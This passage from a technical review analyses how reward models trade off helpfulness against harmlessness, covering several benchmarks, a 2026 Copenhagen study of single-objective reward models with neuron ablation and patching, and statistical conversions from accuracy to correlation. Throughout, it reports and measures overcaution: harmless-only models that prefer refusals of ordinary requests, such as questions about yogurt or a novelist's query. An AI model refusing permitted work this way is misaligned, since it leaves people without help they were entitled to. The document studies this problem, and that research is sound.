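On HH-RLHF, but not on BeaverTails, raising the harmlessness weight beyond the middle of the range made assistants worse on both goals, according to the held-out models. This happened with every training method in the comparison, which suggests that the cause was the reward model rather than MAESTRO.

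Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts. HH-RLHF contains many ordinary requests, which an assistant rewarded for refusing will refuse needlessly. They describe the BeaverTails prompts as "genuinely harmful", so refusing is the correct response. By their explanation, the harmless-only model has the same fault on both datasets, but the BeaverTails prompts don't reveal it. The nearly identical agreement figures, 26.0% and 26.1%, are consistent with this.

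However, "genuinely harmful" is too strong for some of the prompts. One BeaverTails example in the paper is about which animals one can hunt for fun. The assistant refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness, but with equal weights it listed deer, ducks and other game and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. Many people would call the second response more helpful and no more harmful.

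Harmless-only models score below chance on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, possibly because they apply a learned preference for saying little to ordinary questions too. The yogurt refusals fit this explanation. The error needn't involve a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because refusing to discuss yogurt doesn't prevent any harm.

### Strong reward models ranked on both criteria

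At first, the results of *RMB* seem to show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict even when the labels give credit for being harmless in a helpful way. GPT-4 made these labels by listing the features of a harmless response to each request and then scoring the candidates out of five. On samples of the data, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.

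The benchmark doesn't judge the same responses on both criteria, though. It has 2,134 ordinary requests for helpfulness and a separate set of 1,021 red-team prompts for harmlessness. Its evidence for a trade-off comes from ranking ten strong models on each test:

| Model | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 10 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 5 |
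| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 5 | 3 |
| Skywork critic 70B | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 1 |
| InternLM2-7B reward | 8 | 7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 9 | 2 |
| Skywork critic 8B | 10 | 6 |

Eurus, InternLM2 and Starling are reward models that output a score, while the others are language models that compare responses and write a verdict. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.57, on a scale where −1 means exactly reversed and 0 means unrelated.

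Ten models are too few to establish much. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 8% of the time. Leaving out Claude alone changes the correlation to −0.42. Claude may also have come last because its safety policies led it to give neutral verdicts on harmful material, which *RMB* notes sometimes happened with language models used as judges.

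The selection of the models matters even more. The benchmark tested 19 models, and over all of them the same calculation gives a correlation of about +0.55, so models that judged helpfulness well usually judged harmlessness well too. Choosing models for a high overall score can turn a positive correlation negative. A model that is mediocre on helpfulness only gets into the top group if it is very good on harmlessness, and vice versa, just as the less talented members of a successful sports team tend to be the harder workers. (One of the ten doesn't belong there by overall score. Replacing the smaller Skywork critic with the Skywork reward model that came sixth gives −0.67, but the selection problem is the same.)

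The ranks in the table come from a test in which a model must place the best response above every alternative in a list. On simple pairs, the same ten models have a correlation of about +0.35. The sample is so small that removing the two Skywork critics, whose harmlessness scores are suspiciously identical in both tests, changes the correlation to −0.29.

None of the 19 models failed in the way Anthropic reported for single-criterion models. On pairs, every model scored above 50% on both criteria, and the lowest score was 54.5%. Claude ranked last of the ten on harmlessness but chose the less harmful response in 76.4% of pairs.

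## The 2026 Copenhagen study of single-objective reward models

Four years after Anthropic's experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova, at the University of Copenhagen, again trained reward models on either the helpful or the harmless half of HH-RLHF alone. They tested the models on newer public benchmarks, which include many pairs where one response answers the request and the other refuses. In these pairs, the helpful-only models nearly always scored the answer higher and the harmless-only models the refusal, whether or not the request was dangerous.

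### Fifty-four small reward models

The researchers started from six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three sizes of SmolLM2, a newer family from Hugging Face. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model from each language model. They did this with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. Each run went through its data twice, and they kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons. They adjusted all of each model's weights because they wanted to examine individual neurons afterwards, whereas the Berkeley team had adjusted only a small set of added weights.

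Only about a quarter of HH-RLHF concerns harmlessness, so the harmless-only models presumably trained on about a third as many comparisons as the helpful-only ones. Anthropic, by contrast, had used the same number for every mixture. The smaller dataset doesn't seem to have hurt the harmless-only models' accuracy on harmlessness comparisons, which was 70–74% depending on the base model. The helpful-only models scored 69–75% on helpfulness comparisons.

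The paper reports each model's accuracy on HH-RLHF only for the half it was trained on, so it doesn't repeat Anthropic's measurement and has no figure directly comparable to SteamSHP-XL's 34.2%. Its cross-accuracies come from three benchmarks whose tasks the researchers sorted into helpfulness and harmlessness. In RewardBench and *RM-Bench* (2024), a model compares two responses, while in *RewardBench 2* (2025) it has to pick the one correct response out of four.

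### Refusals against answers

The table gives average accuracies over the six base models, in per cent.

| Task | Correct response | Chance | Helpful-only | Harmless-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous (RewardBench) | Refusal | 50 | 0.2 | 95.8 |
| Refusals Offensive (RewardBench) | Refusal | 50 | 18.7 | 99.0 |
| Do Not Answer (RewardBench) | Harmless reply | 50 | 11.2 | 88.7 |
| XSTest should-refuse (RewardBench) | Refusal | 50 | 11.5 | 98.7 |
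| Safety should-refuse (RM-Bench) | Refusal | 50 | 8.3 | 97.4 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | Depends on the prompt | 25 | 11.1 | 69.7 |
| XSTest should-respond (RewardBench) | Answer | 50 | 91.4 | 5.8 |
| Safety should-respond (RM-Bench) | Answer | 50 | 91.7 | 11.6 |
| AlpacaEval Easy (RewardBench) | Better answer | 50 | 87.4 | 17.8 |

Refusals Dangerous has 100 pairs, each with a refusal from GPT-3.5 and a response from an uncensored model that Lambert and colleagues checked by hand for dangerous content. The 18 helpful-only models scored the refusal higher in four of 1,800 comparisons.

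The two XSTest rows are the most informative, because they test the same preference in both directions. XSTest is a set of prompts for catching needless refusals. Some of its prompts are really dangerous, while others only sound it, such as a novelist's question about how to describe an assassination. In RewardBench's version, every pair has one response that complies and one that refuses, at least partly. The refusal is correct in 154 pairs and the answer in 250. A rule that ignores the prompt and always prefers the same kind of response gets one set entirely right and the other entirely wrong:

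| Rule or model | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the refusal | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless-only models | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Always prefer the answer | 0 | 100 |
| Helpful-only models | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Mixed models | 86.1 | 63.9 |

The harmless-only models score within six points of the first rule on both sets, and the helpful-only models score within twelve points of the second rule.

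How much did the danger of the request affect their choices? The harmless-only models preferred the refusal in 98.7% of the pairs with a dangerous request and in 94.2% of the pairs with a harmless one. For the helpful-only models, the figures were 11.5% and 8.6%. Each kind of model therefore chose the refusal only three to five points more often when there was a good reason to refuse. Neither kind had much need to learn the difference, since nearly all of its training prompts came from one of Anthropic's two tasks. (The harmless-only models may still have preferred refusals more *strongly* on dangerous requests, which accuracy wouldn't show.)

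The labels in the two sets don't conflict. In the results of Lambert and colleagues, ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, is right on 100% of the should-refuse pairs and 87.2% of the should-respond pairs. Some public models in those results lean towards refusing everything or answering everything, but none leans as far as the Copenhagen models. The lowest accuracy on the should-respond pairs is 16.8%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the Copenhagen harmless-only models. On the should-refuse pairs, the lowest is 15.6%, compared with an average of 11.5% for the helpful-only models.

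### From refusal pairs to Anthropic's comparisons

A helpful-only model with 0.2% accuracy on Refusals Dangerous would almost certainly score much higher on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Lambert and colleagues ran their public models on both kinds of test, and two of those models had trained for helpfulness alone:

| Model | Refusals Dangerous | XSTest should-refuse | Anthropic, harmlessness |
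|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 3.0 | 20.1 | 38.4 |
| Peking group's first helpfulness model | 3.0 | 15.6 | 38.0 |

(Meta's figure for SteamSHP-XL on Anthropic's harmlessness data was about four points lower.)

Both models rank refusals below compliant responses nearly as consistently as the helpful-only Copenhagen models do, and both score just under 40% on Anthropic's data. The Copenhagen models would probably score about the same on that data. In many red-team comparisons, both responses comply or both decline, so ranking refusals lower doesn't determine which response scores higher.

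The harmless-only models' accuracy on helpfulness comparisons is harder to estimate. The nearest public equivalent is the Peking group's cost model, which is right on 99.4% of the should-refuse pairs and 35.2% of the should-respond pairs. It scored 54.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, slightly above chance. But it had trained on some ordinary requests, and its preference for refusals is clearly weaker, so the Copenhagen models could well score below 50%.

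### Ordinary requests

The last row of the first table covers AlpacaEval Easy, a set of 100 ordinary requests, each with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the much weaker Alpaca-7B. The harmless-only models scored Alpaca's answer higher 82% of the time, and refusals can't explain this result.

GPT-4 Turbo writes more than Alpaca. For example, when asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe, GPT-4 Turbo listed the ingredients and gave ten numbered steps, while Alpaca wrote a short paragraph. Lambert and colleagues left this pair out of the benchmark because both recipes had errors. A harmless-only model that has learned from red-team data to prefer responses that say little would tend to score the longer recipe lower.

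RewardBench has two more sets of this kind. In AlpacaEval Hard, the better answers come from a strong open model and the worse ones from an older OpenAI model, and the harmless-only models were right on 15.8%. In AlpacaEval Length, the answers from the two sources have almost the same average length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters, and the harmless-only models were right on 37.5%, still well below chance. This suggests that length matters a good deal but isn't the only factor. However, the better answers in the Length set come from Llama 2's chat model, and a harmless-only model might score them higher for their cautious manner, regardless of length.

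### Polished answers to the wrong question

The harmless-only models do better than the helpful-only ones on one group of helpfulness tasks. These tasks come from LLMBar, a test that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built to detect when a response's appearance misleads a judge, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

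| LLMBar set | Pairs | Helpful-only | Harmless-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 61.4 | 44.4 |
| Neighbor | 134 | 23.5 | 74.3 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 22.8 | 64.7 |
| GPTOut | 47 | 40.7 | 63.7 |
| Manual | 46 | 20.7 | 65.5 |

The last four sets are adversarial. For Neighbor, Zeng and colleagues paired each instruction with a similar but clearly different one they had found. The correct response is a weak model's answer to the first instruction, and the wrong response is a more polished answer to the second, usually from a stronger model. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the second instruction. For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote a response that was meant to look good but be unhelpful or incorrect. The researchers wrote the Manual pairs themselves.

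Tanwar and Atanasova point out that these sets penalise superficial helpfulness, and count the sets among the tasks that benefit from features learned for the opposite objective. On this reading, harmlessness training made the models less likely to favour answers that only look good.

The harmless-only models may also simply rate elaborate answers lower. In the adversarial sets the elaborate answer is usually wrong, so a model that does this would score well even if its ratings didn't depend on whether either response follows the instruction. The way Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs strengthens this effect. They collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. The remaining pairs were mostly ones that a judge with conventional preferences gets wrong. A helpful-only model that shares those preferences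 will tend to score below 50% on them, and a model with the opposite preferences above 50%.

The other results fit the second explanation better. If the harmless-only models could tell which response follows the instruction, they should score above chance on the Natural set, where the pairs come from ordinary preference data. They scored 44.4%, and none of the six base models reached 50%. On AlpacaEval Easy, where the elaborate answer is usually the good one, the harmless-only models were wrong more than 80% of the time.

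A model whose scores don't come from training on harmlessness comparisons can show the same pattern. Lambert and colleagues also tested chat models as judges by measuring how much their training had raised the probability of each response. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very small chat model, was right on 9% of AlpacaEval Easy and 75.4% of Neighbor. It was right on 65.3% of AlpacaEval Length, so its low scores for good answers seem to come mostly from their length. The harmless-only models stay below 50% even on Length, so something besides length probably also lowers their scores for good answers.

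Separating the two explanations requires pairs in which the same correct and incorrect content appears in both plain and elaborate form. *RM-Bench* has such pairs, and reports accuracy separately for cases where the wrong response is more elaborate, where the styles match, and where the right response is more elaborate. On one of its safety sets, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family scores 49.0% when the wrong response is more elaborate and 94.9% when the right one is. A robust model would have about the same accuracy in all three cases, and a model biased against elaborate answers would do worst when the right response is more elaborate. Tanwar and Atanasova ran this benchmark but report only one average per task. On chat questions, the helpful-only models average 49.6% and the harmless-only models 50.1%. These averages could come from guessing, or from strong and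 opposite style biases whose effects cancel out.

The harmless-only models' advantage is also inconsistent. On Focus, a part of *RewardBench 2* that tests whether models prefer answers that stay on the question, they average 37.3%, above the 25% expected by chance, while the helpful-only models average 20.6%, below it. But with the largest base model, the helpful-only model scores 41.7% and the harmless-only model 30.9%.

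### Mixed models and specialists

Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed models often did worse than the specialist for the task, and they interpret this as substantial interference between the two goals. For instance, mixed models had 41.6% accuracy on Refusals Dangerous, compared with 95.8% for the harmless-only models.

Much of this gap comes from scoring each kind of task separately. A harmless-only model gets 98.7% on the should-refuse pairs of XSTest by preferring the refusal almost every time, which lowers its score on the should-respond pairs. Across the two kinds of pairs, the harmless-only models average 52.2%, the helpful-only models 51.4% and the mixed models 75.0%. The mixed models preferred the refusal in 86% of the pairs with a dangerous request and 36% of the pairs with a harmless one. This 50-point difference is far larger than that of the harmless-only or helpful-only models,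 so the mixed models had learned to take the request into account.

Accuracy on HH-RLHF is better evidence of interference, because there each specialist is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The table compares the specialists' average accuracy, each measured on its own half of the data, with the mixed model's accuracy over both halves. It also includes the mixed model's XSTest results.

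| Base model | Specialists, HH-RLHF | Mixed, HH-RLHF | Mixed, should refuse | Mixed, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.5 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.5 | 68.5 | 89.6 | 67.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.1 | 73.2 | 98.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 69.7 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.7 | 68.2 | 90.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 70.6 | 64.7 | 88.1 | 59.7 |

The smallest SmolLM2 model loses about six points when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the middle one loses four, and the largest loses only one. The largest is also much better than the smallest at recognising requests that should be refused, and is no more likely to refuse harmless ones. The GPT-2 models don't follow this pattern. GPT-2 Large loses the most of the three, although its results when trained on both criteria varied a good deal between seeds.

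The mixed models may have been weak on harmlessness partly because about three quarters of their training comparisons were about helpfulness. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers reweighted the data. If they had given the harmlessness comparisons more weight, as in Anthropic's second experiment, the mixed models might have preferred refusals more often when refusing was correct.

Even so, it is surprising that they scored below chance on Refusals Dangerous and on Do Not Answer (31.2%) but 87.0% on Refusals Offensive. Perhaps a mixed model applies the helpfulness standard to requests for dangerous instructions because they look more like ordinary how-to questions than offensive prompts do, but the paper doesn't test this.

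### Neurons that the two specialists share

For the study's newest contribution, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that seemed to matter most in each reward model, using a score based on the size of their activations. Most of these neurons were in the last third of the network's layers.

They then set the activations of the top-ranked neurons to zero. In the harmless-only models, XSTest accuracy fell by 27 points on the should-refuse pairs and rose by 27 on the should-respond pairs. In the helpful-only models, it rose by 16 points on the should-refuse pairs and fell by 21 on the should-respond pairs. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote one kind of behaviour and often suppress the other.

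The neurons clearly matter, but the second half of that conclusion is less certain. On all eight harmlessness tasks, in both kinds of specialist, removing the neurons moved accuracy towards chance and never past it. The same would happen if the damage made the models' choices more random, because that would raise any accuracy far below 50%. The researchers also found that the scores of preferred and rejected responses moved closer to zero after the removal, which fits a general weakening of the models' preferences.

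Because all three reward models start as copies of the same base model, one can compare them neuron by neuron. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of important neurons in two models, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Between the helpful-only and harmless-only models it was about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer gave 30%. If the two sets are equally large, an overlap of 50% means that each model shares two thirds of its important neurons with the other, compared with 46% by chance. This is clearly more than chance, though the raw figure of 50% makes it look more striking than it is.

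In the mixed models, the shared neurons mattered most. Removing them lowered scores by 10.0 points on the harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on the helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons important to only one specialist lowered scores by at most 1.2. The shared group is probably about twice as large as either of the others, which would explain only part of the difference.

Do these neurons do the same job in both specialists? To find out, the researchers copied activations from a specialist into the mixed model as it processed the same text, a technique called activation patching. They did this once with the helpful-only model as donor and once with the harmless-only model, and compared the effects on the mixed model's accuracy. A task scored +1 if both donors moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average scores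 were:

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, as a control for the shared ones | +0.375 | +0.09 |

If every patch had some effect, the score of −0.50 means that the two donors pushed in opposite directions in three quarters of cases with the shared neurons, while they pushed in the same direction in about 69% of cases with random neurons. The result was fairly consistent across the eight harmlessness tasks, none of which had a positive score with the shared neurons or a negative score with random neurons. There was hardly any conflict on the helpfulness tasks.

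Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons hold incompatible representations, and that interference in those neurons is a key reason mixed models do worse. The test may not fully support the first claim. Suppose some neurons respond to signs of a refusal, and they are more active after harmlessness training, and less active after helpfulness training, than in the mixed model. Patching from the two donors would then have opposite effects, even though the neurons represent the same thing in all three models.

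Opposite effects were also predictable on tasks where one donor is almost always right and the other almost never is. The patching further shows that these effects arise largely through neurons that both specialists use. The score records only the direction of a change, so a shift of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of twenty points, and the experiment can't show how much the conflict lowers accuracy.

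### Would larger models behave the same way?

These results come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, while Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this limit to the computing power needed to adjust every weight, and they suggest testing larger models and other model families in future work.

The limit matters most for the results on mixing. Anthropic found that larger models combine the two criteria with less loss, and the SmolLM2 models show the same trend over a much smaller range. If a mixed model of 1.7 billion parameters is within a point of the specialists on HH-RLHF, interference between shared neurons may be mainly a problem of small networks, which have little capacity to keep the criteria separate. Or the interference may persist in larger models without affecting their accuracy much. Nobody seems to have repeated the patching test on a model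 large enough to tell.

Making single-objective models larger is less likely to fix their one-sidedness. Anthropic's models scored below chance on the other kind of comparison even at 52 billion parameters. In the Copenhagen study, the harmless-only SmolLM2 models' accuracy on XSTest requests that deserve an answer fell from 8.3% to 6.0% to 4.4% as model size increased. A larger model can't learn from red-team prompts alone how people want an assistant to treat a novelist, although it may have learned more about that in pretraining.

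## What an accuracy figure implies about correlation

Correlation is the usual measure of how opposed two sets of scores are. It ranges from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for perfect agreement, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Converting a cross-accuracy into a correlation requires assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

### From agreement to correlation

For any pair of responses, let $D_1$ be the number of points by which the first response leads on helpfulness, and $D_2$ its lead on harmlessness. Either can be negative, and the two criteria agree when $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same sign. Suppose that $D_1$ and $D_2$ are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Their averages are zero, because it is arbitrary which response comes first. After rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1,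 we can write

$$D_1 = X, \qquad D_2 = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Y$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent normal variables. Now plot $(X, Y)$ as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. $D_1$ is positive when the point lies within 90 degrees of the arrow along the $X$ axis, and $D_2$ is positive when it lies within 90 degrees of a second arrow, at an angle $\delta$ to the first, where $\cos\delta = \rho$. The signs differ only in two wedges, each of angle $\delta$, so the criteria disagree with probability $\delta/\pi$. This gives

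$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

*Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) uses the same angle-based argument. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces the result to a 1909 paper by Greiner. In terms of accuracy $a$, the result is $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$.

If we treat the reward model's ranking as one criterion and the labels as the other, SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons implies a correlation of −0.48. The Berkeley harmless-only model's 49.5% on helpfulness implies −0.02. Meta's Safety model, which was trained partly on helpfulness data, scored 55.4%, which implies +0.17. A correlation of −0.48 is moderate, since one set of score differences would account for only about 23% of the variation in the other.

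The differences don't have to be exactly normal. According to *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020), the same relation holds for all elliptical distributions, including some in which extreme values are much more common than in the normal distribution. The arcsine formula also roughly fits the two small reward models that Lee, Cho and Park ran on the same responses. If the models' rank correlation is Spearman's, a formula in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) converts it to a $\rho$ of −0.67. The arcsine formula then predicts agreement on 26.7% of pairs, close to the actual 26.0%.

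Other distributions can break the formula completely. In an invented example, helpfulness favours one response by one point and harmlessness favours the other by one point in 70 of every 100 pairs. In the other 30, both criteria favour the same response by three points. The criteria agree on 30% of pairs, so the formula gives −0.59. But the few agreements are much larger than the many disagreements, and the actual correlation is

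$$\frac{0.3 \times 9 - 0.7 \times 1}{0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx +0.59$$

An accuracy figure alone can't determine the correlation between the scores, because the share of misranked pairs stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of them, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out. The $\rho$ from the formula is the correlation that normally distributed differences would need in order to produce the observed agreement, but the correlation between the actual scores may be quite different.

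### Reversed labels

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is reversed, that such mistakes are equally likely on every pair, and that the model would agree with a share $q$ of the correct labels. The model matches a label either when it agrees with a correct one or when it disagrees with the correct one and the label is reversed. Its measured accuracy is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$$

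which gives $q = (a-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) has the equivalent result for classifiers, where symmetric label noise only rescales and shifts the error. Noise of this kind doesn't change which of two models is better. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves, for a broader class of noise, that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on clean ones. The estimated correlation, however, can change a great deal.

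If Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers made independent mistakes at the same rate, their 63% agreement implies an error rate $\varepsilon$ of about 0.25. The 34.2% accuracy then becomes a $q$ of about 18%, and the correlation goes from −0.48 to −0.84. The table gives the correlation for other values.

| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy 34.2% | Accuracy 49.5% | Accuracy 55.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
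| 0% | −0.48 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| 10% | −0.58 | −0.02 | +0.21 |
| 15% | −0.65 | −0.02 | +0.24 |
| 20% | −0.74 | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| 25% | −0.84 | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| 30% | −0.95 | −0.04 | +0.41 |

The correction scales up an accuracy's distance from 50%, so it hardly changes the Berkeley figure, which is already close to 50%. For SteamSHP-XL, the result ranges from moderate to almost complete opposition, depending on $\varepsilon$.

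The true correlation is probably somewhat less extreme than −0.84, which is close to the limit of what this correction allows. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites human agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 63%, those rates imply that about 14% and 16% of labels are reversed. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, no model can match more than $1-\varepsilon$ of them. Meta's Safety model matched 74.7% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels, so $\varepsilon$ is at most about 25%. At exactly 25%, that model would have to be right about harm on 99% of pairs, which seems unlikely.

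The same limit rules out some higher estimates. For instance, GPT-4 reversed 38% of harmlessness labels for Liu and colleagues, but that can't be the rate of random mistakes in the whole test set. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions. With that much noise, SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% would imply a correlation of almost −1, but no model could match more than about 66% of the labels.

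Real workers probably make more mistakes on close calls, as do the simulated annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Reversing the label on a near-tie loses little information, since the model's own ranking of such a pair is close to random. Suppose that each worker perceives the difference in harm with a normally distributed error. By the arcsine formula, the perceived difference then has a correlation of $\cos(\pi\varepsilon)$ with the true one, and we can correct the original −0.48 by dividing it by $\cos(\pi\varepsilon)$. With 25% of labels reversed ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), the result is −0.67 instead of −0.84.

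Both corrections assume that the workers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's preferences. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) makes the same assumption to calculate how many noisy test labels are worth one clean label, and derives separate bounds for the case where it fails. The assumption could easily fail for SteamSHP-XL, for example if response length influenced both the red-teamers and the model. In the worst case, correcting a quarter of the labels could move the accuracy by 25 points, to 9% or 59%, and the correlation could then be anywhere from −0.96 to +0.29.

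### The reward model's own mistakes

A helpful-only model is also an imperfect judge of helpfulness. If it ranks a random share $\eta$ of pairs differently from an ideal judge of helpfulness, this pulls its cross-accuracy towards 50% in the same way as label noise:

$$2a - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(1-2\eta)(2q-1)$$

Here $q$ is the share of pairs on which the two criteria themselves agree. The model's own accuracy gives an estimate of the combined effect. For an ideal judge, own accuracy would be 100% with clean labels, so if the noise is the same in both test sets, own accuracy satisfies $2a_{\text{own}} - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(1-2\eta)$. SteamSHP-XL's own accuracy was 66.8% in Meta's tests. Dividing one equation by the other gives

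$$2q - 1 = \frac{2 \times 0.342 - 1}{2 \times 0.668 - 1} = \frac{-0.316}{0.336} \approx -0.94$$

and $q$ is about 3%. Helpfulness and harmlessness would favour opposite responses in 97 of every 100 pairs, and their correlation would be almost exactly −1.

This is hard to believe. In many red-team comparisons both responses comply or both decline, and it would be strange if the more helpful one were nearly always the more harmful one. At least one assumption must be wrong, most likely the assumption that the model's mistakes about helpfulness are unrelated to harm. A model that scores any answer above any refusal will sometimes score an answer above a polite refusal that people would find more helpful, and each such mistake also lowers its accuracy on harmlessness. SteamSHP-XL's helpfulness accuracy was also measured on ordinary requests, and it may be lower on red-team prompts.

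Without that assumption, the two accuracies constrain the correlation surprisingly little. Suppose that both came from the same pairs, with clean labels and normal differences. The model's scores would have a correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness and −0.48 with harmlessness. The three correlations have to be compatible with each other, which limits the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness to

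$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \approx -0.24 \pm 0.76$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the model's two correlations. The range is −1.00 to +0.52. The top of it is possible because the model captures only part of what makes a response helpful, and the part it misses could go together with harmlessness. Label noise concentrated on close calls narrows the range, since it means that the model tracks both criteria better than the raw figures suggest. If such noise reversed 25% of labels, the top would fall to about +0.04. This gives somewhat better grounds for thinking that the criteria are opposed on these pairs, but it still includes no correlation at all.

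Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Choices between two items can never fully determine how far people's valuations of different items rise and fall together. If all items are equally popular on average, for instance, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Choices from three items do determine these correlations. The result concerns correlations between items, not between criteria, so it doesn't rule out the conversions here.

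### One average, two groups of pairs

The conversion can also mislead when a test set mixes refusal pairs with other pairs. In another invented example, 40% of a harmlessness test set consists of refusal pairs, and a helpful-only model ranks 10% of them as labelled. It ranks 55% of the other pairs as labelled. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 55\% = 37\%$$

The formula turns 37% into a correlation of −0.40. Applied to each group separately, it gives −0.95 for the refusal pairs and +0.16 for the rest. A correlation of −0.40 suggests a moderate conflict throughout the data, but this test set has an extreme conflict in one group and a slight agreement in the other. The overall figure also changes with the share of refusal pairs, although the model ranks each kind of pair exactly as before:

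| Share of refusal pairs | Overall accuracy | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% | +0.02 |
| 40% | 37.0% | −0.40 |
| 80% | 19.0% | −0.83 |

RewardBench's 740 safety pairs include 490 where refusing is correct and 250 where answering is correct. The helpful-only models of Tanwar and Atanasova were right on 11% of the first set, which implies a correlation of about −0.95, and on 91% of the second, which implies about +0.96. Weighted by the size of each set, their accuracy averages 38%, which would imply a correlation of −0.37.

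*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the usual loss fits a reward model to people's preferences averaged over the pairs in the training data, so common kinds of pair count most. Even under ideal conditions, the paper's guarantee that the model recovers those preferences covers only pairs that the data could contain. A helpful-only model trained on ordinary requests therefore has no such guarantee for red-team conversations.

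$\rho$ describes a particular set of pairs, as ranked by a particular model and labelled by particular people. It changes with the prompts and with the assistant that writes the responses, so there is no single correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Test set sizes

An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and in about 95% of samples the measured value falls within two standard errors of the true one. Near 50%, each percentage point of accuracy is worth about 0.03 of correlation. The table shows how far some of the published figures are from guessing.

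| Model and test | Accuracy | Pairs | Standard error (points) | Standard errors below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL, Anthropic harmlessness | 34.2% | 2,307* | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-J, cleaned harmlessness | 45.3% | 1,284 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Berkeley harmless-only, helpfulness | 49.5% | 2,341* | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Berkeley helpful-only, safety pairs | 47.6% | 187 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Copenhagen harmless-only, AlpacaEval Length | 37.5% | 95 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
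| Copenhagen harmless-only, LLMBar Natural | 44.4% | 100 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Copenhagen helpful-only, LLMBar GPTOut | 40.7% | 47 | 7.2 | 1.3 |

The asterisks mark sizes that assume the full published test set for Anthropic's base data was used. Liu and colleagues break that set down by category. Neither Meta nor Siththaranjan and colleagues give the number of pairs they used.

Chance could explain both Berkeley figures and the last two Copenhagen ones. The Berkeley helpful-only model's result is the least informative of the large-model results, because the range within two standard errors runs from a correlation of −0.30 to +0.15. The harmless-only model's 49.5% is much more precise, with a range of −0.08 to +0.05. If the pairs are one population, this is good evidence that the correlation between that model's ranking and the labels is near zero.

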